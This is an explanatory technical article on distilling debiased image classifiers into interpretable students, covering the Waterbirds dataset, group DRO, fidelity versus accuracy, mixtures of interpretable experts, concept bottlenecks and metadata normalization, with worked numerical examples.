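# Distilling a debiased model into an interpretable one, and what happens when the teacher is biased

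## What is the procedure, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Neural networks that classify photographs, sentences or medical scans often learn to depend on a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data, and they fail on inputs where that feature is missing or accompanies a different label. One remedy is to retrain the network so that it stops using the feature, and then train a simpler model, whose reasoning a person can read, to reproduce the retrained network's answers. Researchers call this second step knowledge distillation. The network that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Most experiments on bias in distillation use students that are themselves neural networks, and only a few use readable ones, so it matters which kind of student a result concerns.

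### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem under control. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted each one onto a new scene: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and every other species as a landbird, and the classifier has to tell the two apart. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which leaves these counts:

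| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four numbers come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and Lee and Lee's *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) give the same counts but swap the bird labels, so that the 3,498 become waterbirds on water. The original paper, by Sagawa and colleagues, confirms the labels in *Mind the GAP*. It reports 4,795 training images in total and names waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56. The swap affects how to read the accuracy for each group. Lee and Lee's row with 56 images, where an ordinarily trained network scores only 33.8%, most likely describes waterbirds on land, despite its label.

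The background in a Waterbirds image is a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with it. A duck in a forest, for example, is still a waterbird. A confound is a variable associated with both the input and the label. In Waterbirds the confound and the cue are nearly the same, since the confound is the kind of scene and the cue is the trees or waves in the picture. They can differ more clearly in medical scans, where the confound might be the hospital that produced the scan and the cue might be a marking that its scanner leaves in the corner of the image.

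Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all examples with the same label and shortcut value. The 4,555 images in the two large groups are called bias-aligned because the shortcut indicates their correct label, while the other 240 are called bias-conflicting because it indicates the wrong one.

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water would be right on (3,498 + 1,057) / 4,795 = 95.0% of the training images. But it would be wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, would be zero.

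Ordinary training does little to discourage such a solution. Its usual name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ over all n training examples:

θ_ERM = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the overall average with the average loss in whichever group g currently has the highest:

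θ_DRO = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_(i in g) ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here n_g is the number of examples in the group, so a group of 56 images can now dominate the objective. Someone has to label the background of every training image, but the finished model doesn't need these labels at test time.

With settings tuned for each method, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.0% average and 63.7% worst-group accuracy with ERM, and 93.5% and 91.4% with group DRO. The averages make the biased model look slightly better because the researchers reweighted them to match the skewed proportions of the training set. The test set itself is balanced within each class, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. A classifier that used only the background would get 95.0% with the reweighting and 50% if every test image counted equally.

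After a single pass through the data, the ERM network had 93.8% average test accuracy and 6.7% in its worst group, very close to the background-only classifier. With much longer training it fitted every training image, including the 56, but its worst-group test accuracy was still only 60.0%. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that this happens because a large network can use the shortcut for most of the data and memorise the few exceptions. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise in simulations, large models no longer did worse than small ones on the worst group. Perfect training accuracy on the rare groups is therefore weak evidence about what the model relies on, and a student that learns from the same images can go wrong in the same way.

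### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation began as a way to save computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) to compress a large teacher model, or an ensemble of them, into a student small enough to deploy. The student learns from the teacher's class probabilities (soft labels), either alongside or instead of the dataset's class labels (hard labels). A soft label gives the student more information about each image than a hard label does, because it includes the probabilities the teacher assigned to the other classes.

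Lee and Lee write the usual loss for the student as

L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the hard label: minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. L_KD is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's softened probabilities q, that is, Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k) summed over the classes k. It is zero when the two distributions match. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, so that at α = 1 the student never uses the hard labels at all. (Some papers attach α to the other term, which is an easy way to misread a result.)

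The softening works through a temperature τ. A network first computes a raw score z_k for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Suppose the teacher's logits are 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird. At temperature τ = 1, it gives waterbird a probability of 0.98. At τ = 4, the value Lee and Lee use, it gives 0.73. The ranking is the same, but landbird's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and the student has to match these softer probabilities. Because a high temperature scales the gradients by 1/τ², Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft part of the loss by τ² when they mix it with hard labels.

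With only two classes, the soft label reduces to one number, the teacher's confidence, which can still carry bias. A teacher might classify a duck as a waterbird on any background but be noticeably less confident when the background is a forest. A student trained on its soft labels would learn that difference in confidence.

The student trains on a set of inputs called the transfer set. It can be the teacher's own training data or something else, and it needs no hard labels if α = 1. Hinton and colleagues distilled a recogniser of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the transfer set. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 14 after the researchers raised its built-in offset for that class. A neural student can therefore learn a good deal from its teacher about cases it has never seen, which is encouraging for rare groups. But the correction required knowing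 what was missing and choosing the offset that gave the best test performance.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the student and teacher give the same answer. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) stress that fidelity is distinct from accuracy, and they found it surprisingly hard to achieve. With enough transfer data, a small digit recogniser matched its teacher's answers on over 99% of test images. A larger image network fell well short of that, even though the student and teacher had the same architecture. More transfer data raised this student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy, because its differences from the teacher had made it the more accurate of the two.

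Later findings on how fidelity relates to performance are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity never reached 100%, but that students that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between fidelity and performance in language models, with the similarity of generated text as one measure of fidelity. The students in all of these studies are neural networks.

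A single fidelity figure on skewed data can hide a complete failure to transfer the debiasing. On the Waterbirds training images, a background-only student's fidelity to a perfect teacher is 95.0% overall but zero on the 240 images where the background doesn't match the bird. Fidelity therefore has to be broken down by group, just as accuracy does.

### The three steps

An interpretable student is a model whose decision rule a person can read, such as a short logical formula, a decision tree or a linear model. For images, the rule usually uses concepts, which are human-named attributes like "forest" or "grey leg" that a separate component predicts from the picture. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines such a student with shortcut removal.

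1. Find the shortcut. Distil the original, biased network into readable rules and look for concepts that have no business there, such as a forest in a rule about birds.
2. Remove it from the teacher. Ghosh and colleagues retrain the network with metadata normalization, a layer that strips out the part of the internal features that a known variable predicts.
3. Distil the retrained teacher into a new interpretable student, and check whether the unwanted concept has gone from its rules.

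Distillation thus happens twice, once from a teacher known to be biased and once from a teacher that is supposed to be debiased. "Debiased" here means that somebody trained or edited the teacher to stop using a known shortcut. The last step is meant to help determine whether that worked.

The usual reason for using a teacher is accuracy, even though training an interpretable model directly on the labels would be simpler. On a task with 200 bird species, Ghosh and colleagues report 88% accuracy for the black-box network and between 65% and 77% for single concept-based models trained directly. Their student, a mixture of interpretable experts that each handle part of the data, gets 86% on the 90% of images it covers, and 84% once an opaque network handles the rest.

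This advantage disappears on a dataset of animal photographs with rich concept annotations, where the best directly trained models reach 88% and the mixture reaches 87%. The comparison is also between several experts and a single model, so some of the gain on birds may come from having more experts rather than from the teacher.

Another reason is that training on the labels of a skewed dataset rewards the shortcut, and readable models could be especially prone to learning it. The rule "water background means waterbird" is very short and right 95.0% of the time, so a learner that prefers short rules will tend to choose it.

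But a debiased teacher does not obviously solve this. If it classifies the training images correctly, its top answers are the same as the hard labels, so the short rule agrees with them just as often. Any protection has to come from the teacher's probabilities, its answers on new images without the skew, or its internal features. Ghosh and colleagues use the internal features to predict the student's concepts, and drop any concept that they cannot predict with at least 70% validation accuracy. If the retrained teacher no longer represents forests, the student cannot use a forest concept in its rules.

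Another reason to distill, unrelated to accuracy, is to learn how a particular network decides, which requires a model of that network. A tree trained on the labels describes the dataset and may classify well without showing how the network decides. Distillation for this purpose depends on fidelity to the network, which is why Stanton and colleagues call good fidelity crucial when the aim is interpretability.

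### Where bias can enter

A student can end up biased by different routes, and they call for different fixes.

The simplest failure is a teacher that is still biased. The student learns the teacher's shortcut, and matching the teacher more closely makes the problem worse. This is useful in the detection step, where the student must reproduce the shortcut to reveal it, but as a final product the same student would be useless on a duck in a forest. The symptom is that the teacher and student do badly on the same groups.

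In the less intuitive case, the teacher is debiased but the transfer set is biased. The teacher handles all four groups well, but the student sees mostly bias-aligned images, where it can match the teacher's answers by looking at the background. Lee and Lee found that standard distillation often produced biased neural students under these conditions. The symptom is that the student's accuracy varies across groups while the teacher's is even.

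Most debiased teachers probably still have some bias. Even the group DRO model with 91.4% worst-group accuracy misclassifies about one in twelve images in that group. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) compared teachers and students across several debiasing methods on language and image tasks, again with only neural students. On average, the students relied more on shortcuts than their teachers did, and the researchers conclude that a student might amplify whatever bias its teacher has left. This is plausible, but the experiments do not isolate that effect, because the training data also contained the shortcut. A student that does worse than its teacher may have amplified the teacher's remaining bias or learned the shortcut directly from the data.

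## How does a black box teach an interpretable model?

In this literature, a black box is a network whose reasoning nobody can read from its weights. An interpretable student can copy a black-box teacher's answers, reuse its internal features, or do both, and the faults it inherits depend on which of these it does. The mixture of interpretable experts, which Ghosh and colleagues used in their shortcut experiment, does both. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives the full design and tests it on photographs of birds and other animals, images of skin lesions, and chest X-rays.

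### Turning features into concepts

To predict concepts from an image, the researchers split the trained network f⁰ into two parts:

f⁰(x) = h⁰(Φ(x))

The feature extractor Φ turns an image x into a long list of numbers, and the classifier h⁰ turns that list into a prediction. The researchers freeze Φ, so its weights stay the same while the student trains.

A projection t maps the features to concept values. For birds, t learns from attribute labels that come with the photographs. The collection, CUB-200, has 11,788 images and 312 noisy attributes, and the researchers use a cleaned set of 108. Their skin images have no such labels, so they borrow eight concepts from another dermatology dataset. For each concept they find a linear boundary between the features of images that show it and the features of images that don't. If q is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, an image's value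 for the concept is

c = ⟨Φ(x), q⟩ / ‖q‖²

This measures how far the image's features reach along q.

The 70% threshold for admitting a concept applies to either t's validation accuracy or its AUROC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is a weak test for rare concepts. If 10% of birds have grey legs, a predictor that always predicts "no grey legs" is 90% accurate and would pass, although its AUROC is 0.5.

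Because t works from the features rather than the classifier's output, the student may have access to information that the teacher doesn't use. If someone debiases a teacher by changing only h⁰, the teacher's answers might stop depending on the background while Φ still encodes it. "Forest" would then pass the 70% test as easily as before.

### Routing, distilling and repeating

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round adds one expert. In round k, a selector π^k looks at an image's concept values c and gives the probability, between 0 and 1, of sending the image to expert g^k. The expert predicts the class from the same concept values. For image j, the loss is

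L^k = ℓ(f^(k−1)(x_j), g^k(c_j)) · π^k(c_j) · Π_(i=1 to k−1) (1 − π^i(c_j))

The first factor, ℓ, measures how far the expert's prediction is from the prediction of the current teacher, f^(k−1). It is the usual distillation loss. For birds with a ResNet-101 teacher, the temperature is 10, and the weights are 0.9 on the teacher's soft labels and 0.1 on the hard labels. For chest X-rays, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. A small entropy penalty also pushes the expert to rely on few concepts for each class.

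The factor π^k makes an image count more when the selector is likely to send it to this expert. The product is the probability that all the earlier selectors passed the image on. Round k trains only π^k and g^k and keeps everything from earlier rounds fixed.

With this loss alone, the selector could get a perfect score by sending the expert nothing. The researchers prevent this by dividing the average loss by the coverage ζ, the average routing probability, and adding a penalty λ · max(0, τ − ζ)² when coverage is below a target τ. (This τ is unrelated to temperature.) The target is 20% for each of the six bird experts, and 60%, 20% and 15% for the three chest X-ray experts.

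Half of the training objective is an auxiliary loss that scores the expert on all images, regardless of what the selector chooses. The researchers explain that without this loss, the expert would focus on its quota of images before learning any relevant features and would overfit to the wrong subset.

The researchers then train a new teacher for the remaining images. They subtract the expert's output from the current teacher's output, r^k = f^(k−1) − g^k, and train a network f^k to approximate the difference. They keep Φ frozen and retrain only the last few layers, mostly on images that no expert has taken. This residual network becomes the teacher for the next round. From the second round on, each expert therefore learns to match a residual network, which is only an indirect way of matching the original network.

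The routing probabilities in this example are invented. In round 1, the selector assigns 0.3 to a photograph of a bay-breasted warbler with a multicoloured back, so the photograph has weight 0.3 in the loss of expert 1 and 0.7 in the loss of the residual network. In round 2, the new selector assigns it 0.8, so its weight for expert 2 is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the remaining 0.14 goes on to round 3. These three weights add up to 1 because each photograph has a fixed total weight, which is split between the experts and the remainder.

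After training, each expert either takes a sample or passes it on, with a threshold of 0.5. The warbler's 0.3 for expert 1 is too low, so it goes to expert 2, which classifies it. In Ghosh and colleagues' example, a multicoloured back appears only in expert 2's rules for bay-breasted warblers, a solid belly pattern only in expert 1's, and grey legs only in expert 4's. A single interpretable model gave the same generic rule for every bird of this species.

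They repeat the rounds until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the last residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. (Their paper on shortcuts gives only the 90% condition.) They include the accuracy condition because a network that does badly on the remaining images is not a reliable teacher for them.

### How readable are the rules?

Each expert is a small neural network, and the experts for birds have a layer of 10 hidden neurons. An expert's first layer gives every concept an attention weight for each class, and the researchers extract the rules from those weights. For a given image, they keep only the concepts whose weight is at or above the 99th percentile and check whether the expert still predicts the same class. If it doesn't, they lower the cut-off by one percentile and try again. They combine the remaining concepts into a logical expression with "and", "or" and "not",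 which they describe as first-order logic.

The check shows that the surviving concepts are enough to produce the expert's answer on that image, but the same rule may not work on other images. Understanding how the expert behaves in general therefore requires collecting many such rules.

The length of the rules depends heavily on the teacher. With a vision transformer as the teacher, expert 3 needs about 6 concepts on average to classify a rhinoceros auklet correctly. With ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, it needs about 80. One of the ResNet experts uses 105 of the 108 available concepts. A person inspecting a rule with 80 conditions would have trouble noticing one background concept among them.

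### The price of readability

Two older designs help show what the experts gain. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced the concept bottleneck, in which a network first predicts human-labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) instead converts a trained network into such a model by finding concepts in its features and fitting a simple classifier on top. A hybrid version adds an opaque correction to the output for every image.

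Ghosh and colleagues compare these with their experts on the 200 bird species and on effusion, excess fluid around the lungs. The effusion data consist of 220,763 frontal chest X-rays, with concepts that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

| Model | Birds, ResNet-101 (accuracy) | Effusion, DenseNet-121 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.79 |
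| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Post-hoc hybrid | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Experts only | 0.86 (90% coverage) | 0.87 (98% coverage) |
| Experts plus residual | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The bird experts score 0.86 on the easier 90% of images, while the black box scores 0.88 on all of them. For the total to fall to 0.84, the residual network must get only about two-thirds of the remaining 10% right, give or take a few points for rounding. The black box also does poorly on those images, so its accuracy on the images the experts cover must be higher than 0.88. The fair comparison is over all images, where the experts and residual network together score four points below the black box on birds and five points below it on effusion.

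The hybrid does slightly better than the experts plus residual on both tasks, although the difference on effusion means little because the hybrid's standard error there is 0.07. But the hybrid applies an opaque correction to every image, while the experts' decisions have no opaque part for the images they cover. The selector that picks the expert is still a neural network, and the concept values come entirely from neural networks.

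The concept bottleneck's 0.65 also makes the experts' advantage look larger than it is. In an appendix, the researchers report that a stronger single model, Havasi and colleagues' (2022) bottleneck with yes-or-no concept values, scores 0.81 on birds without a teacher. With a vision transformer, the differences are smaller still. The black box scores 0.92, the experts plus residual 0.90, and a plain concept bottleneck 0.86.

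Some of the remaining errors come from wrongly predicted concepts rather than from the experts' rules. Ghosh and colleagues replaced 20 predicted concept values with the true ones for the hard images that go to the last two transformer-derived experts, and the accuracy of the whole mixture rose from 91% to 96%. An expert can therefore have a sensible rule and still give a wrong answer because a concept such as leg colour was predicted incorrectly.

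### What other interpretable students can copy

People were extracting readable models from neural networks long before deep learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in the mid-1990s, among the early methods. TREPAN grows a decision tree that imitates a trained network, using the network to label both the original data and extra, artificially generated inputs. It uses only the network's outputs, not its internal features, so it works with any kind of teacher, but the tree's own inputs have to be readable already. It therefore suits a table of patient records, while a tree over raw pixels would explain very little. For images, *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) mentions models that place a decision tree on top of predicted concepts.

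Most such copies are approximate and match the teacher only on a finite set of inputs. An exact copy is possible when the teacher is made of trees. According to the survey, Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to compile any random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest decision tree that gives the same output on every possible input. That tree could still be too large for anyone to read, and it reproduces every mistake the ensemble makes.

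An additive model is another readable student for tabular data. It predicts a score by adding up separate contributions from the features:

s(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each f is a curve that a person can plot, such as the contribution of age to a risk score. An additive student can copy curved relationships but not interactions between features. If the teacher treats prior arrests differently for young and old defendants, the student has to average the two patterns. Adding a term for that pair of features solves this, but there are many possible pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a large pretrained model as the teacher to choose the pairs.

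Post-hoc concept bottlenecks use the teacher's features but not its predictions, since their final classifier learns from the hard labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues can transfer the concepts from other datasets or from text descriptions, so they don't need concept annotations for the training images. They say in their abstract that conversion doesn't reduce performance. In the figures from Ghosh and colleagues, this holds much better for the hybrid (0.85 on birds) than for the fully interpretable version (0.76).

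Finding concepts in a finished network also has drawbacks. On one of the tasks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.84 for a network trained with the bottleneck and 0.72 for linear probes fitted after training. The paper adds that accurate probes are necessary but not sufficient for a correct interpretation, because knowing a direction that predicts a concept well isn't enough to change that concept alone inside the network.

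*Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) has a similar name but a different method. It uses a large pretrained teacher to find better directions for concepts such as colour or texture, then uses those directions to make a student less sensitive to an unwanted concept. The student remains an ordinary neural network, so its decisions are no easier to interpret than before.

### Newer students choose their concepts from the teacher

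The 2023 experts depend on a predefined list of concepts. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that if the list lacks something the task requires, accuracy can fall below the black box's, however good the classifier on top is. Several methods from 2026 instead look for concepts in the teacher's features and name them afterwards.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, begin with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the teacher's features from units, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each unit stands for one recognisable thing. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, then proposes a name for each unit based on ten images that strongly activate it and ten that do not. It also marks the concept as present or absent in up to about a thousand images. The researchers train a concept layer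 on these marks and a sparse linear classifier on the true class labels.

They tune the classifier so that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score. At that setting the results are:

| Task | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.67% | 73.70% |
| Skin lesions | 79.37% | 72.75% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.15% | 72.18% |

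The three-point accuracy loss on birds is close to the four-point loss from 2023, and the interpretable model here uses only about five concepts per decision, with no opaque residual. However, the two losses are not directly comparable because the black box here is weaker, a ResNet-18 with 76.67% accuracy rather than a ResNet-101 with 88%. Part of the interpretable model's accuracy may also come from concept leakage, where concept values carry more information than their names suggest. De Santis and colleagues say that their limit on the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

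*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar method. It extracts concepts from a network's features and has a language model summarise and score them. It then rebuilds each image's features from a few selected concepts, and a linear layer predicts the class.

In these methods the teacher mainly provides features. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, also use its answers, though chiefly to decide which concepts the student should have. Their teacher is a small neural classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor, and their candidate concepts again come from a sparse autoencoder. In each round they find the linear combination of the chosen concepts that best fits the teacher's outputs, and they call what it fails to explain R. A candidate concept with activations c_j over the dataset then gets the score

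s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

and the candidate with the highest score joins the student. To keep the search short, they consider only concepts that are active in parts of the input that matter to the teacher's prediction but not yet to the student's. On a set of ten easy image classes, for instance, round 11 added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. When the selection is complete, the final linear classifier trains on the true labels.

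Stammer and colleagues report that the student matches its teacher on most of six image datasets, stays within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and outperforms it on flowers. On five of the six, it needs 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear model over the full dictionary. The student still uses 145 concepts on average across the image datasets. Many inputs need far fewer because the classifier can stop as soon as it is confident, and two concepts were enough for one photograph of a gorilla.

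These results suggest that the 2023 experts lost accuracy more because of their particular list of concepts and training method than because readable models are less accurate in general. However, the results come from standard test sets, where a shortcut that helps in training usually helps in testing too.

### Copying the teacher and being right are different goals

If a teacher classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly, a student with perfect fidelity repeats the ten mistakes and is also 90% accurate. A perfectly accurate student disagrees with the teacher on those ten images, so its fidelity is 90%. No student can have both perfect fidelity and perfect accuracy, and the weights in the distillation loss determine which one training favors.

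Consider a waterbird on land to which the teacher wrongly gives a landbird probability of 0.8. A student trains with weight α on the teacher's probabilities and 1 − α on the correct label. At temperature 1, a student flexible enough to fit this image freely reaches its lowest loss when its landbird probability is

α · 0.8 + (1 − α) · 0 = 0.8α

With α = 0.9, as for the ResNet bird experts, that is 0.72, so the student repeats the teacher's mistake. (At the temperature of 10 that Ghosh and colleagues use, it would be about 0.74.) The student answers waterbird only when α is below 0.625. A small weight on the hard labels therefore does little to correct the student when the teacher gives the wrong answer a high probability.

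A student meant to reveal the teacher's shortcut, as in the detection step, has to repeat the mistakes the shortcut causes, while one meant for deployment has to avoid them. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge under the heading "Faithfulness, Not Correctness" that their method reproduces a teacher's shortcut, but they expect the small number of concepts to make it easier to spot.

Their experiments on text show how a weak teacher affects accuracy. The task was to sort sentences from medical abstracts by their role, and one teacher used a language model's next-word probabilities without any training for the task. Its balanced accuracy (the average over classes) was about 28%, calculated from the reported gap. The student did better, at 43.8%, because its final classifier had learned from true labels. But a linear model over the full dictionary of concepts reached 70.9%. The poor teacher had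 apparently caused the wrong concepts to be selected, and the true labels could only partly make up for that. With a trained teacher on the same task, the student reached 76.0% with 100 concepts.

Cross-validation can also determine how much the student relies on the teacher. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a new sparse linear model for every test case, using the real training data plus one artificial data point. This point is placed at the test case, and its target is the teacher's prediction. Its weight depends on how the student's error compares with the teacher's in cross-validation, so an inaccurate teacher has less influence. This makes sense for accuracy, but it would be a poor choice for auditing the teacher, because the teacher's influence shrinks when it has errors worth finding.

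*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trains two transparent models on the same data. The first learns to reproduce the risk scores of a proprietary system, and the second learns to predict the actual outcomes. Differences between the two models suggest where the system's scores differ from actual outcomes. For example, if the contribution of age rises much more steeply in the first model than in the second, the system may be giving age too much weight. The paper applies the method to four datasets, on recidivism risk, police stops, policing in Chicago and loans, using recorded scores without access to the systems that produced them.

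The comparison assumes that the auditor has the features the system used, so Tan and colleagues also devised a statistical test for missing features. The test indicated that the data ProPublica published on COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, probably lacked at least one important feature. A student can't faithfully copy a dependence on a feature missing from its data, and it may attribute the effect to a correlated feature instead.

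Rudin (2019), as summarised in the survey on combinatorial optimization, objects to all approximate copies because they add another layer of opacity and possible error between people and the model that makes the decision. This objection is strongest when the black box stays in use and the student only explains it. If the student replaces the black box, its rules describe the decisions people get, and low fidelity matters only to the extent that it makes those decisions worse.

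Studies therefore need to report fidelity and accuracy separately, as *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) does for neural students. There, distillation raised agreement with the teacher while accuracy stayed about the same. Ghosh and colleagues' main comparison gives only accuracy. On birds, their black-box teacher is right on 88% of the test images, and the student, which consists of the experts plus the residual, is right on 84%. These accuracies would allow the two to agree on 96% of images if the student repeats all of the teacher's wrong answers, but on only 72% if they never make a mistake on the same image. A rule from the experts would be much better evidence about the teacher in the first case than in the second.

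## How is a shortcut removed from the teacher?

A student would copy the mistakes that a shortcut causes in its teacher, so the teacher has to be corrected first. Ghosh and colleagues do this with metadata normalization. This section explains three of the many alternatives, each of which intervenes in a different place. All four methods require the shortcut to be known already, but they need different amounts of labelling.

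| Method | What it changes | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata normalization | Features inside the network | The shortcut's value for every image, in training and in use |
| Group DRO | All the weights, through the loss | The class and shortcut value of every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | The final layer | A few hundred images, balanced across the groups |
| Sparse-autoencoder editing | The features that enter the final layer | The shortcut's value for as few as 50 images |

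The evidence here concerns neural classifiers that could serve as teachers, before any student is involved.

### Subtracting the confound from the features

Statisticians have long "regressed out" a variable from tables of measurements by fitting the measurements as a linear function of it and keeping what the fit doesn't explain. *Metadata Normalization* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does the same to the features inside a network while it trains. It regresses out "metadata", which here means any variable that describes an image without being part of the input, such as the scene behind a bird or the scanner that produced a scan.

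Take one feature and write its values on the N training images as a list f. Put the metadata in a matrix X, with a row for each image and a column for each variable. Least squares gives the coefficients β that bring Xβ as close as possible to f:

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ f

The normalization layer subtracts the fitted part and passes on the remainder:

r = f − Xβ

The layer does this for every feature. A feature with no linear relation to the metadata has a β near zero and passes through almost unchanged. The layer has no trainable weights.

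There is an obvious problem with this when the metadata variable is a confound. Since the background is associated with the label, a feature that tracks the bird also tracks the background to some extent, and the regression removes part of both. Lu and colleagues therefore add the label y to the regression, but subtract only the metadata's part:

f = Xβ_X + yβ_y + r

output = f − Xβ_X

The output keeps the label's part, yβ_y, along with the remainder. Lu and colleagues use this version in their experiments.

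### A worked example

Let y be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and let b be 1 for a water background and 0 for land. Each variable is 1 on half the images, and the two agree on 95% of all images. One feature equals 2b + y, so it responds twice as strongly to the background as to the bird.

If the regression uses only b, the slope is 2.9, because the feature averages 2 + 0.95 = 2.95 on water and 0.05 on land. Subtracting 2.9b leaves y − 0.9b. If the regression also includes y, the slope for b is 2, because water raises the feature by exactly 2 within each class. Subtracting 2b then leaves y.

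| Image | Share of data | Original feature | After regression on b alone | After regression on b and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 47.5% | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 2.5% | 2 | −0.9 | 0 |

(The slope of 2.9 assumes that X includes a constant column, which gives the fit an intercept. Subtracting the intercept as well would shift every value in the fourth column by the same 0.05. Without a constant column the slope is 2.95.)

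Regression on b alone nearly erases the difference between the two kinds of bias-aligned image, which make up 95% of the data. They end up 0.1 apart, down from 3. A threshold could still separate them in this noiseless example, but a little noise would hide the difference. The effect of the background also reverses. Within each class, water used to raise the feature by 2 and now lowers it by 0.9.

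In the training data, the label has a correlation of 0.9 with the background, so the correct output, y, does too. The feature should therefore be independent of the background within each class, rather than uncorrelated with it overall. Lu and colleagues measure dependence separately for each class in their synthetic experiment.

When the network classifies a new image, y is unknown, but the layer doesn't need it because it uses the β_X stored from training. It does need b, so a person or a detector has to identify the background of every new image. Errors in b create a new bias. In the example, a waterbird on land has a feature value of 1. If a detector mistakes the forest for water, the layer subtracts 2 and outputs −1, which is lower than the output for any landbird in the last column.

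### Estimating the fit from a batch

Networks train on small batches, and their features change after each one, so the layer has to re-estimate β every time. Lu and colleagues compute XᵀX once over the whole training set and take the rest from the current batch:

β ≈ N (XᵀX)⁻¹ · (average of x_i f_i over the batch)

Here x_i is the metadata of image i, and in the version with labels it also includes y_i. The layer keeps a running average of β across batches for use after training.

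The estimate is noisy when the batch is small. A strong shortcut makes this worse, because only the bias-conflicting images distinguish the effect of the background from that of the bird. If a batch in the worked example has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds but no bias-conflicting images, the formula gives a slope of 1.58 for both b and y, instead of the true slopes of 2 for b and 1 for y, and the layer outputs y + 0.42b. With 5% bias-conflicting images, about one in five batches of 32 would contain none.

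Lu and colleagues' synthetic experiment suggests that batch size matters a great deal in practice. They generated two classes of 1,000 small images, each showing several blobs. Two blobs carried the true cue, with intensities from 1 to 4 in one class and from 3 to 6 in the other. A third blob had the same ranges, but they treated it as metadata. Because the ranges overlap, a network that uses only the true cue can reach at most 83.3% accuracy, while one that also uses the third blob can reach about 94.4%. The network without the layer reached 94.1%, so successfully removing the shortcut should lower its accuracy to about 83%.

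In one experiment, the layer follows only the first fully connected stage, and in another it also follows the convolutional stages. The table reports dependence as the squared distance correlation between features and metadata, which also detects nonlinear relations and is zero when the two are independent.

| Images per batch | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, several layers | Dependence, one layer | Dependence, several layers |
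|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90.7% | 89.5% | 0.189 | 0.181 |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 82.8% | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| 2,000 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 0.028 | 0.003 |

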